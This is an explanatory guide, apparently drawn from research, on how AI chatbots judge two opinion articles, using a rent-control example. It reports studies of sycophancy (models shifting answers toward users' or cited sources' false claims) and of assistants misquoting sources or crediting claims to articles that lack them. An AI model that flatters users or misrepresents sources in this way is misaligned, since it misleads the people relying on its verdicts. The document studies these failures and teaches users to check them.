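Shapira and colleagues tested this with newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. They varied only the claim's supposed source.

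Like Atwell and colleagues, they found that a user's unsupported claim had more influence than the same claim from a neutral third party. But claims from apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, had much more influence than the user's. When a credible source and the user backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having been more accurate in the past.

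Another experiment tested whether the models were agreeing with the user to win approval. In one version, the model was told that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, it was told that only an independent grader would see it. A model that agrees to win approval should agree less when the user won't see its answer, but the user's false claim had about the same effect in both versions. However, the model was also told in both versions that its score depended only on being correct, which might have weakened any tendency to please.

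These results suggest that much of what looks like deference to the user is a general tendency to trust what is in the prompt. Sycophancy is hard to remove because this tendency is also useful. In a comparison that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was better at resisting unsupported opinions but much less likely to accept a good correction. Telling the models not to defer to the user made all of them less responsive to reliable sources as well.

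The researchers found a similar connection inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Of the billions of weights (adjustable numbers) in each model, they found the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, and their other abilities hardly suffered, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. A separate search for the weights behind accepting those corrections found about a third of the same 1,000, so the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights.

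Making a model more consistent in general doesn't solve the problem either. Training that made Gemma-4 4B reverse its moral choices less often barely changed its sycophancy.

The explanation fits stated opinions better than feelings. Li and colleagues found that a user's loneliness softened verdicts more than any other emotion, even though loneliness has almost no bearing on whether a juror should have disclosed a connection to the defendant. This is hard to describe as too much trust in a claim, because the user has made no claim about the matter. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the same weights produce overly positive feedback on a user's work. An author who asks about her own article may therefore face a different problem from a reader who says that B is right.

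The debates in Nogueira and colleagues' study mix the two. A judge who hears arguments for only one side should move towards that side if the arguments are new. But a large model's training data already includes many arguments for and against the death penalty, so a familiar one should have little effect. A model that ends up supporting the death penalty with one user and opposing it with the next has given too much weight to the arguments in each conversation. With two opposed articles in the prompt, a model has even less reason to move towards the user's side, because it already has both sides' arguments in front of it.

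### What users notice and what they prefer

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods used to test for sycophancy up to early 2025, such as asking "Are you sure?" or giving the model a description of the user. None of the studies they examined measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Only one used human raters, who rated the model's general performance. Batzner and colleagues suggest a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", for what these experiments measure.

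The criticism is fair when the question is whether a reply is tactful or flattering, because that depends partly on how the reply comes across. The students in Jain and colleagues' study came closer to providing evidence of this when they rated how well explanations matched their politics, but nobody asked them whether the match was excessive.

Users' perceptions matter less for the reliability of a verdict. If a chatbot picks article A only because the user wrote it, the verdict is unreliable whether or not the user notices. Li and colleagues base their definition on the psychologist Edward Jones's work on ingratiation, which holds that flattery often works only if the other person doesn't realize the speaker has adjusted their own opinion. If so, a survey of users would miss the most successful cases.

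People often seem to like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), as Yang and colleagues summarize it, found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. The preference may be fairly weak, since participants in Stray and colleagues' study rated balanced answers only a little below ones that took their own side. The effect on trust is less straightforward. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which agreeing with users increased their trust when the model was otherwise less friendly.

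Agreement can also do harm that a rating doesn't measure. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Science* reporting that sycophantic replies made people less inclined to be considerate and more dependent on the chatbot.

Yang and colleagues cite research in which truthfulness was the most common thing people asked of AI. People can want truthfulness and still prefer replies that agree with them, because they can see at once whether a reply agrees with them but usually can't see whether it is right. A reader who sincerely wants to know which rent-control article is better may still give a higher rating to the chatbot that picks their favourite.

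## Whether it has represented the two articles accurately

A chatbot can hold both articles to the same standard, ignore the user's opinion, and still give a bad verdict because it has misrepresented one of them. This can happen in four ways:

- **It never opened the article.** The user sends a link, and the chatbot describes what an article with that title would probably contain.
- **It read only part.** The tenant's story at the start of article A reaches the model, but the exemption for new homes near the end doesn't.
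- **It misstated a claim.** Article A reports that rents rose more slowly in one city, and the chatbot writes that they fell.
- **It dropped a qualification.** Article B reports a reduction in most of the studies that examined supply, and the chatbot writes "studies show that supply falls".

Pasting in the complete text largely prevents the problems with access. It doesn't stop a chatbot from misstating a claim or dropping a qualification.

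### What reaches the model

A model can use only the text and images that the software around it passes on, and these depend on the product and on how the user supplies the article.

| How the user supplies the article | What usually reaches the model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | The words the user copied | The copy lacks charts and footnotes, includes menus and reader comments, or exceeds the length limit |
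| Uploaded file | Text that software extracts from the file | Columns run together, a scan produces garbled words, or the software passes on only some passages |
| Web link | The address and whatever the software can fetch | A paywall or block stops the software, or it fetches only a short extract |

When a file is long, some products search it for passages that match the question. If the user asks which article has better evidence, the search might find the paragraphs with figures and miss the one where the author explains the limits of those figures.

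Links are the least predictable option, partly because many publishers tell AI companies' software not to collect their pages. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes how the British think tank IPPR analysed more than 2,500 links in AI answers to news queries. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, which blocks this kind of software, but the BBC accounted for 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers. IPPR didn't test whether the tools could open a link from a user, but the same link may well work in one chatbot and fail in another.

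A chatbot may describe an article even if it can't open the page. The web address often contains the headline, which can reveal the topic and the author's position, and the model's training data may include the author's earlier work. For example, a chatbot asked about a new article by Kholodilin could describe his 2024 count of studies instead. Much of the description might be correct, which would make the mistake hard to notice. But if the new article were about schemes that exempt new homes, the chatbot would be comparing article A with the wrong text.

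### How journalists graded AI assistants' news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large test of how AI assistants handle news. The procedure in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was as follows:

1. The organizers chose 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"
2. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.
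3. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions the assistant had added.
4. They called an accuracy problem "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

The table shows how often they found significant problems. The last column covers only answers that contained a direct quotation.

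| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 12% |

Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no source. Gemini accounts for much of the 31%, since the rate for the other three together was about 18%. Significant accuracy problems ranged only from 18% to 22% across the four assistants, so Gemini was about as accurate as the others despite its poor sourcing.

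Fifteen percent of the answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's content seriously misrepresented it. ChatGPT cited the Swiss broadcaster SRF for the claim that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but SRF had described the EU as reluctant to criticize Hungary. In another answer, ChatGPT credited a Finnish journalist's article with a point about Orbán and the courts that the article doesn't contain. The point is common in writing about Orbán, so the model may have supplied it from general knowledge.

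Some quotations were wrong too. A British union leader said her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". If a chatbot misquoted article A in this way and then called its tone measured, it would be judging words that aren't in the article.

These rates don't transfer directly to two pasted articles. The assistants had to find their own sources, and many errors came from outdated pages, which can't happen in the same way when the user supplies the text. If the user supplies links instead, errors may be more common than the study found, because broadcasters that normally block AI software removed their blocks for the test. The broadcasters themselves judged how the assistants had used their work, and they want the companies behind the assistants regulated. They also didn't measure how often human journalists make similar mistakes.

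At the time, ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, and both models now have successors. The BBC had found significant problems in 51% of answers in an earlier round and found them in 37% of its own share of answers in this one, although the versions of the assistants and some of the questions had changed. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page about the study by the German broadcaster DW, reports that the EBU and its members want to repeat the research regularly. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership research organization presented a replication with similar results in January 2026.

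### How a qualification disappears

A summary can mislead without misquoting or inventing anything. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* lists among its opening key points that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". Most readers will take this to mean 4% of active users, but the article explains further down that it is 4% of all respondents in 27 markets. Only about 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, so the share among users could be several times higher.

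The same kind of change can reverse a comparison. Suppose that article B relied on a single study instead of a review:

| | In the article | In the chatbot's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Article A | "In one city with rent control, rents rose more slowly than elsewhere." | In one city, rents rose more slowly. |
| Article B | "In one city, the supply of rental housing fell over five years of rent control." | Rent control reduces supply. |

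Each original article uses evidence from one city. The summaries present A's evidence as a local example and B's as a general rule, so B seems better documented. They also make A's answer to the objection about supply, which is to exempt new homes, look weaker. An exemption won't help if any rent control reduces supply, but the city in B's study may never have tried one.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models make such changes. They asked ten models to summarize scientific abstracts and articles, then checked the 4,900 summaries for three kinds of broad conclusion: a statement about a whole category ("rent control reduces supply"), a result in the present tense, and a recommendation. Of the study's 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries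 did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it.

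They also compared summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Some of the changes the researchers counted would not mislead a reader. DeepSeek, for example, changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about surgery for obesity but kept the outcome and the group of patients the same. Llama 3.3 made a more serious change when it called a diabetes drug effective and safe for young people. The original reported only that two specific doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks.

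Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries weren't significantly broader than the originals. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had broad conclusions, twice the number of abstracts that did, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the summaries were no broader.

The newest models in that study date from early 2025. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent ones on a related problem, which is whether a rewritten claim sounds more or less certain than the original. Changing "may reduce supply in this city" to "reduces supply in this city" makes a claim more certain without making it broader. In one task, models rewrote single scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*:

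| Model | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

Newer models therefore still change how certain a claim sounds, but they don't all exaggerate. GPT-5.4 weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them. Part of the effect may come from the newspaper style, though Belem and colleagues found that only 23.9% of news reports written by people about the same findings changed the certainty. GPT-5.4 mini judged the changes, and on a sample of 240 pairs it agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did.

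When smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, summarized, paraphrased or simplified whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. They made claims more certain at least three times as often as less certain. Belem and colleagues haven't yet fully checked this measure of certainty against human ratings, and it covers only claims that still appeared in the new text.

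In this study, the share of news rewrites that were distorted fell from 64.3% to 41.9% when the researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. The remaining distortions were about evenly split between overstatement and understatement. Peters and Chin-Yee got a different result, perhaps because an instruction to preserve certainty is more specific than a warning about inaccuracies, but the models and measures differed too.

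Rewriting a text repeatedly can make it less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain when it paraphrased them once, and 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A user who asks for a summary, then a shorter one, then a table of the main points may get a less accurate account of the articles each time.

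### Whether both articles get the same treatment

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families summarize sets of news articles. Each set covered one event and included articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Another model then labelled every sentence of each summary as left, centre or right. The researchers calculated the share of sentences with each label and subtracted the smallest share from the largest, so a ten-sentence summary with five left, three right and two centre sentences would have a gap of 50% − 20% = 30 percentage points.

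The summaries contained too little of the centrist view and too much of the partisan ones. Changing the order of the articles made no significant difference, though it can change a chatbot's verdict. The largest models weren't the fairest. Instructions to be fair had mixed effects, and they made the summaries leave out more of the people and organizations in the articles. No instruction did much to bring the summaries' tone towards them closer to the articles' own.

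Huang and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, and they measured the political leaning of sentences, not how much space each article received or how strongly the summary stated its claims. Equal space also isn't always fair. If article A makes five points and B makes two, a summary that gives each article 100 words would compress A's points more and probably drop more of their qualifications.

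Even a model that favours neither side will often treat two articles unequally by chance. Suppose that it overstates an article's main finding 30% of the time, close to Claude Opus 4.7's rate in the newspaper task, and that errors on the two articles are independent. It would then overstate exactly one of the two findings 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) and both only 9% of the time. When it overstates both, its choice between the articles may not change, but the user will be too confident in both findings.

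Belem and colleagues checked for a more worrying problem, that models overstate the claims they already agree with, which would add to any uneven scrutiny of the evidence. They found no meaningful connection between the models' beliefs about scientific findings and the changes in certainty, but they didn't test political claims, where the result could be different.

If the chatbot summarizes the articles before giving its verdict, a bad summary can affect that verdict, although a chatbot with both full articles in the prompt can still draw on the original wording. If the user has each article summarized in a separate conversation and pastes only the summaries into a third, the chatbot cannot recover qualifiers the summaries left out, such as "in one city" or "over five years".

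## How to check a comparison

A user can check a verdict by comparing the chatbot's reply with the two articles, and by running the comparison again with one thing changed. Eight steps cover most of the problems described so far:

1. Choose one of the four questions.
2. Paste in the full text of both articles.
3. Remove the names of authors and outlets, and leave out personal opinions.
4. Ask for each article's main claims with exact quotations, and look the quotations up.
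5. Ask for the strongest flaw in each article.
6. Swap the order of the articles.
7. Repeat the question in new conversations.
8. Ask what would change the verdict.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, none of which tested all eight together. The chatbot's replies and results in the rent-control example below are invented.

### Setting up the comparison

Asking specifically about evidence keeps the user from mistaking a judgment about style for one about evidence. For example, the user could ask, "Which article supports its factual claims with better evidence: the first, the second, or are they about equal?" The question allows a tie because a forced choice would hide how close the articles are.

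The model may still apply a different standard from the one you give it. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, rank all the arguments in a debate. When the two sides had taken turns, the models' rankings agreed with one another at only 0.31 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order. Agreement fell to 0.06 when the models were told to rank each argument by how well it withstands the objections actually raised against it. On collections of separately written arguments, the same instruction raised agreement slightly, from 0.34 to 0.39.

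"Better evidence" is a more familiar standard than "better case" and may cause less confusion, but the user should read the chatbot's reasons as well as its verdict. If the chatbot prefers article A because its opening is moving, it hasn't judged which article has better evidence.

Pasting in the full text of both articles keeps the chatbot from judging only part of one. To check for missing text, the user can ask the chatbot to quote the last sentence of each article. In the example, the chatbot quotes B's last sentence correctly but gives a sentence from the middle of A, because the user didn't copy the second part of the web page. Even if both last sentences are correct, a chart or an earlier paragraph could be missing.

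Next, the user makes the comparison blind by deleting the names, giving no opinion, and switching off the product's memory feature if it has one. A name alone can turn a high rating into a zero, as it did when DeepSeek Reasoner rated the statement about Taiwan. But a model may recognize a well-known article without its byline. The name is also sometimes relevant. If A's case depended on interviews that readers can't check, the author's record would be evidence, so the user could restore the name in a later run and see whether the verdict changes.

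Telling the chatbot to ignore the conclusion can't replace these precautions, because the instructions that Zahraei and colleagues tried didn't remove the effect of the models' beliefs.

Users who want the chatbot to consider an opinion without flattering them may be able to reduce the flattery by attributing the opinion to someone else. Research by Dubois and colleagues, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), found that sycophancy is higher when the user makes a statement than when the user asks a question, and higher still when the user expresses a conviction. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which first-person wording made sycophancy worse. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared opinions from users who introduced themselves as experts with the same opinions attributed to someone else, such as "a professor of computer science". The first-person version produced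 more sycophancy, according to the summary in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

Putting an opinion in the third person still leaves it in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues found that newer models followed credible sources more than they followed the user, so "a housing economist thinks B is right" could have a larger effect than "I think B is right". Leaving the opinion out is safer. A user can still include an argument without saying who holds it.

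### Checking the chatbot's account of the articles

A user who has a list of claims and quotations can search the original article for each quotation. This exposes invented or altered quotations, like the ones journalists found in the European Broadcasting Union's test.

In the example, the chatbot gives B's main claim as "Studies show that rent control reduces supply". The accurate quotation underneath begins "most of the studies that examined supply", so the user can see that the chatbot dropped the word "most". The chatbot's list for article A covers the tenant and the rent figures but omits the exemption for new homes. A search can't reveal this kind of omission, so the user also has to compare the list with the article. Even an exact quotation doesn't show that the claim is true.

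Asking for the strongest flaw in each article can reveal uneven scrutiny. Suppose a chatbot favors article B over article A on rent control, and replies that A relies on a single city and that B doesn't discuss tenants who may have to move. The first flaw is in the evidence and the second is in the argument, so the chatbot has questioned only A's evidence. The user then asks about both articles, "Could something other than rent control explain the result?" The chatbot answers that it could for both, but that the problem is more serious for A because it covers only one city. B still comes out ahead, and the user has more reason to accept that now that the chatbot has applied the same test to both articles' evidence.

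A chatbot asked for a flaw in an article will usually supply one, however minor, so getting one for each article doesn't mean the two are equally good. The chatbot can also miss a serious flaw that both articles share.

### Swapping the order and repeating the question

The user can start a new conversation and paste in the articles in the opposite order. This shows whether the verdict changes with the order, but a verdict that stays the same can still differ from human judgement, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found with Gemma-4.

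Swapping the order of the articles once will usually reveal a strong position bias but not a mild one. Suppose two articles are equally good and a model picks the first one 95% of the time. It will name the same article in both orders only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If it picks the first article 60% of the time, it will name the same article in both orders 48% of the time, which one swap can't distinguish from the 50% expected of a model that chooses at random.

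Repeating the question shows how much the verdict varies by chance. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because an earlier verdict in the same conversation becomes part of the input. Some models are much more consistent than others. When Chen and colleagues ran their test with replies from ChangeMyView three times, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer all three times in 89.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for MiniMax-M2.5.

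In the example, the user asks the question about evidence eight times, four times with the articles in each order. The user then does the same with a second question, "Which article is better argued?"

| Question | Verdicts with A first (invented) | Verdicts with B first (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Which has better evidence? | B four times | B four times |
| Which is better argued? | A four times | A twice, B twice |

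Eight identical verdicts allow more doubt than they seem to. If p is the chance of a different verdict on each attempt, the chance of getting none in eight independent attempts is (1 − p)^8. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The chance that the chatbot gives a different verdict next time could therefore be as high as about 31%, though it may be close to zero. This upper limit is 63% after three identical verdicts, 14% after 20, and 5% after 59.

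The 31% limit applies to the average of the two orders, because the user tried both. For either order alone there were only four attempts, so the limit is 53%. The calculation assumes that the company didn't change the model between attempts, and it doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

On the second question, the chatbot chose B in two of the eight attempts, both times when B was first. This might be a sign of position bias, but chance alone would put both verdicts in the B-first group 21% of the time (6 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts). The user can conclude that the chatbot leans towards A on argument, but would need more attempts to tell whether order matters.

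### Asking what would change the verdict

In the example, the chatbot replies that B would lose its advantage on evidence if A cited several studies of schemes that exempt new homes. This gives the user a specific reason to examine, but it may not be what actually affects the verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that model judges were highly stable when researchers repeated a question, but that their verdicts could be reversed when someone challenged them. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their revised explanations showed which verdicts were vulnerable, so asking "How sure are you?" adds little.

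A better check is to change something relevant in one article and ask again in a new conversation. Chen and colleagues did this with scientific claims in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The user could copy article B and replace its review of about 200 studies with a single study of one city. The chatbot's preference for B should then weaken. In the example, it answers "about equal" in three of four attempts. If it had still picked B every time, the user would have reason to suspect that B's tone or conclusion was driving the verdict. Passing this check shows only that the verdict responds to this particular edit.

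Arguing with the chatbot shows how easily its verdict shifts, but a verdict that shifts may still have been right. *Jagged Judges* challenges models with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority and a made-up consensus, in some cases for ten turns. Models judge opposing answers better when they see them side by side than when a user pushes back, so a user with a serious objection should put it in a new prompt along with the articles.

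### A wrong verdict that passes every check

Suppose that article B's author misread the review, and most of its studies of supply found no change. The chatbot still quotes B accurately and examines both articles for the same flaws. It names B in all eight attempts and answers "about equal" when the user replaces the review with a single study. The verdict passes every check but is wrong, because the evidence doesn't support B's main claim.

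The eight steps compare the chatbot's replies with one another and with the two articles. In this case, article B does not match the review it cites, so the user can find the mistake only by opening the review.

A model can also be consistently wrong because of something it learned in training, as GPT-5 mini may have been on some of the hypotheses that Cicek and colleagues tested. Repeating the comparison can't reveal this kind of error, but the earlier steps at least show which claims the verdict depends on. In the example, the user can look up what the review found about supply instead of checking both articles in full.

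### Reversing the conclusion

A chatbot that holds one side to a stricter standard can also give the same verdict eight times. To look for a double standard, a user can give it a matched argument for the opposite conclusion:

1. Copy one article and reverse its conclusion, keeping the structure, the tone and the amount of evidence as similar as possible.
2. Ask about the original and the copy in separate new conversations, for example, "From 1 to 10, how well do the reasons support the conclusion, and what is the biggest weakness?"
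3. Repeat both several times, because scores vary by chance.
4. Compare the scores and the standards in the explanations.

The reversed copy of article A might open with a mother who can't find a home near her children's school because few rent-controlled flats become vacant. It could then report that rents rose more slowly in one city *without* rent control than elsewhere, and answer the objection about displaced tenants by proposing housing allowances.

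In the example, the original averages 4, and the chatbot calls its evidence from one city "merely anecdotal". The copy averages 6, and the chatbot calls the same kind of evidence "limited but relevant". This suggests that the chatbot was too hard on article A. Its earlier verdict on evidence probably still holds, since a review of about 200 studies is stronger than evidence from one city by any reasonable standard. But A's lead on argument may be larger than it seemed.

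Zahraei and colleagues used matched arguments and found that a model could score a bare assertion that agreed with its training higher than a well-crafted argument that went against it.

Perfectly matched versions are hard to write. Readers may find a mother who has to move more sympathetic than one who can't find a flat, for example. If the question is which conclusion is true, the scores can also legitimately differ, because a surprising claim deserves more doubt, so the test works best when the question is how well an author argues. A chatbot that assesses both versions equally carelessly will still pass.

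A stricter version reverses the whole comparison, so that the author who supports rent control cites the large review and the author who opposes it cites the single city. An impartial chatbot should then change its answer about which author has the better evidence. The user should tell the chatbot to assume that the figures are accurate, since it may otherwise reject an invented review that contradicts the real research.

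### Judging one objection at a time

Misra and colleagues think that overall verdicts vary so much between models because they compress many separate judgements into one. Their alternative, GRASP, has two stages. A model first scores how strongly each argument in a debate attacks each of the others, from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then calculates how strong each argument is:

strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

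An attack counts for more if the attacking argument is itself strong. An argument defends another by attacking its attackers.

Suppose the objection that developers will stop building attacks article A's proposal with a score of 0.8. If nobody answers the objection, it has a strength of 1, and the proposal has a strength of 1 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.56. Now add the exemption for new homes, which attacks the objection with a score of 0.5. The objection's strength falls to 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The exemption also defends the proposal by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the proposal's strength becomes:

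(1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.67) = 0.81

With GRASP, agreement between the six models rose to about 0.62, roughly twice the level for overall rankings. In one debate, all six placed an argument for search warrants first or second, whereas without GRASP five of them had placed it anywhere from 5th to 20th.

Some of the improvement may come from averaging, since a debate with 20 arguments has 380 ordered pairs and errors in single scores partly cancel out. Agreement also doesn't show that the scores are valid, and the GRASP scores had little connection with how convincing people found the arguments. Misra and colleagues say the method doesn't measure persuasion or truth, so a false objection can weaken an argument as much as a true one. The same prompt could identify which points and counterpoints belonged together on debate pages written by people, which is some evidence that the individual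 scores are meaningful.

A chatbot user can use the first stage without the formula. The user can ask, "Does the exemption for new homes answer the objection that supply will fall?" rather than asking which article is better argued. The reply is easier to check against the text, but the user has to know which objections to ask about and decide how much each one matters.

### Asking several chatbots

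Asking a second chatbot the same question can reveal that a verdict depends on the choice of model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the same model's verdicts on a repeated comparison agreed 86% of the time, but verdicts from different models agreed only 76% of the time.

Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

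k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

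People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found that the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the majority was right less often (68%) than the average model (71%).

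Using chatbots from different companies didn't help, because they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Hossain and colleagues mention similar training data and methods as possible reasons, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause. Adding weaker models made the panel's votes more independent but didn't reliably make the panel more accurate. On the first set, a mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes but was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models.

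In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the models agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score.

The user should collect each chatbot's verdict before showing it any of the others. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a panel of models was unanimous on 40.3% of cases before its members exchanged views. The figure rose to 76.6% when the researchers showed the models made-up verdicts from their peers, with explanations that contained nothing about the case. That increase was about two-thirds as large as the one produced by a real exchange, so most of the added agreement didn't require a persuasive argument.

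*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that discussion can make judges less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict after a swap 82% of the time on its own, but only 72% after one round of debate with a critic. The researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree, which may explain part of the drop. It worked better to have one model read several independent verdicts and then write its own. With verdicts from four models, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79% to 85% on one set of comparisons. Across all the biases and models tested, however, this method was no better than a single judge. All four models are old by late-2026 standards.

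### Listening to two models argue

Users can also have two models argue opposite sides and then decide for themselves. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In one condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question both. In the other, a single copy argued for one answer, chosen at random.

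| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

People were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19, and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. On COVID-19, the advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

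The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the participant had been right. Only 49.3% of these participants still gave the correct answer afterwards. A debate lets people hear what is wrong with a false argument before they accept it.

The comparison probably overstates how much a debate would help an ordinary user, because the single adviser argued for a false answer about half the time, while a chatbot is normally meant to answer correctly. The 6.9-point gain from the debate itself is a better guide. People also remained overconfident, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser, while always answering "50% sure" would score 0.25.

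Another model can also judge the debate. AI judges without an assigned persona were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers gave them personas with particular demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19.

A user could turn two opposed articles into a debate by asking the chatbot to reply to B on A's behalf in one conversation, and to A on B's behalf in another. The chatbot might defend A by pointing out that many of the studies behind B examined stricter schemes, and defend B by pointing out that A's single city may have had a weak economy. The user can check both points against the sources. Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims that experts had labelled true or false, so their results support using it for questions such as what happened to supply, but not for deciding how much tenants' security should count.
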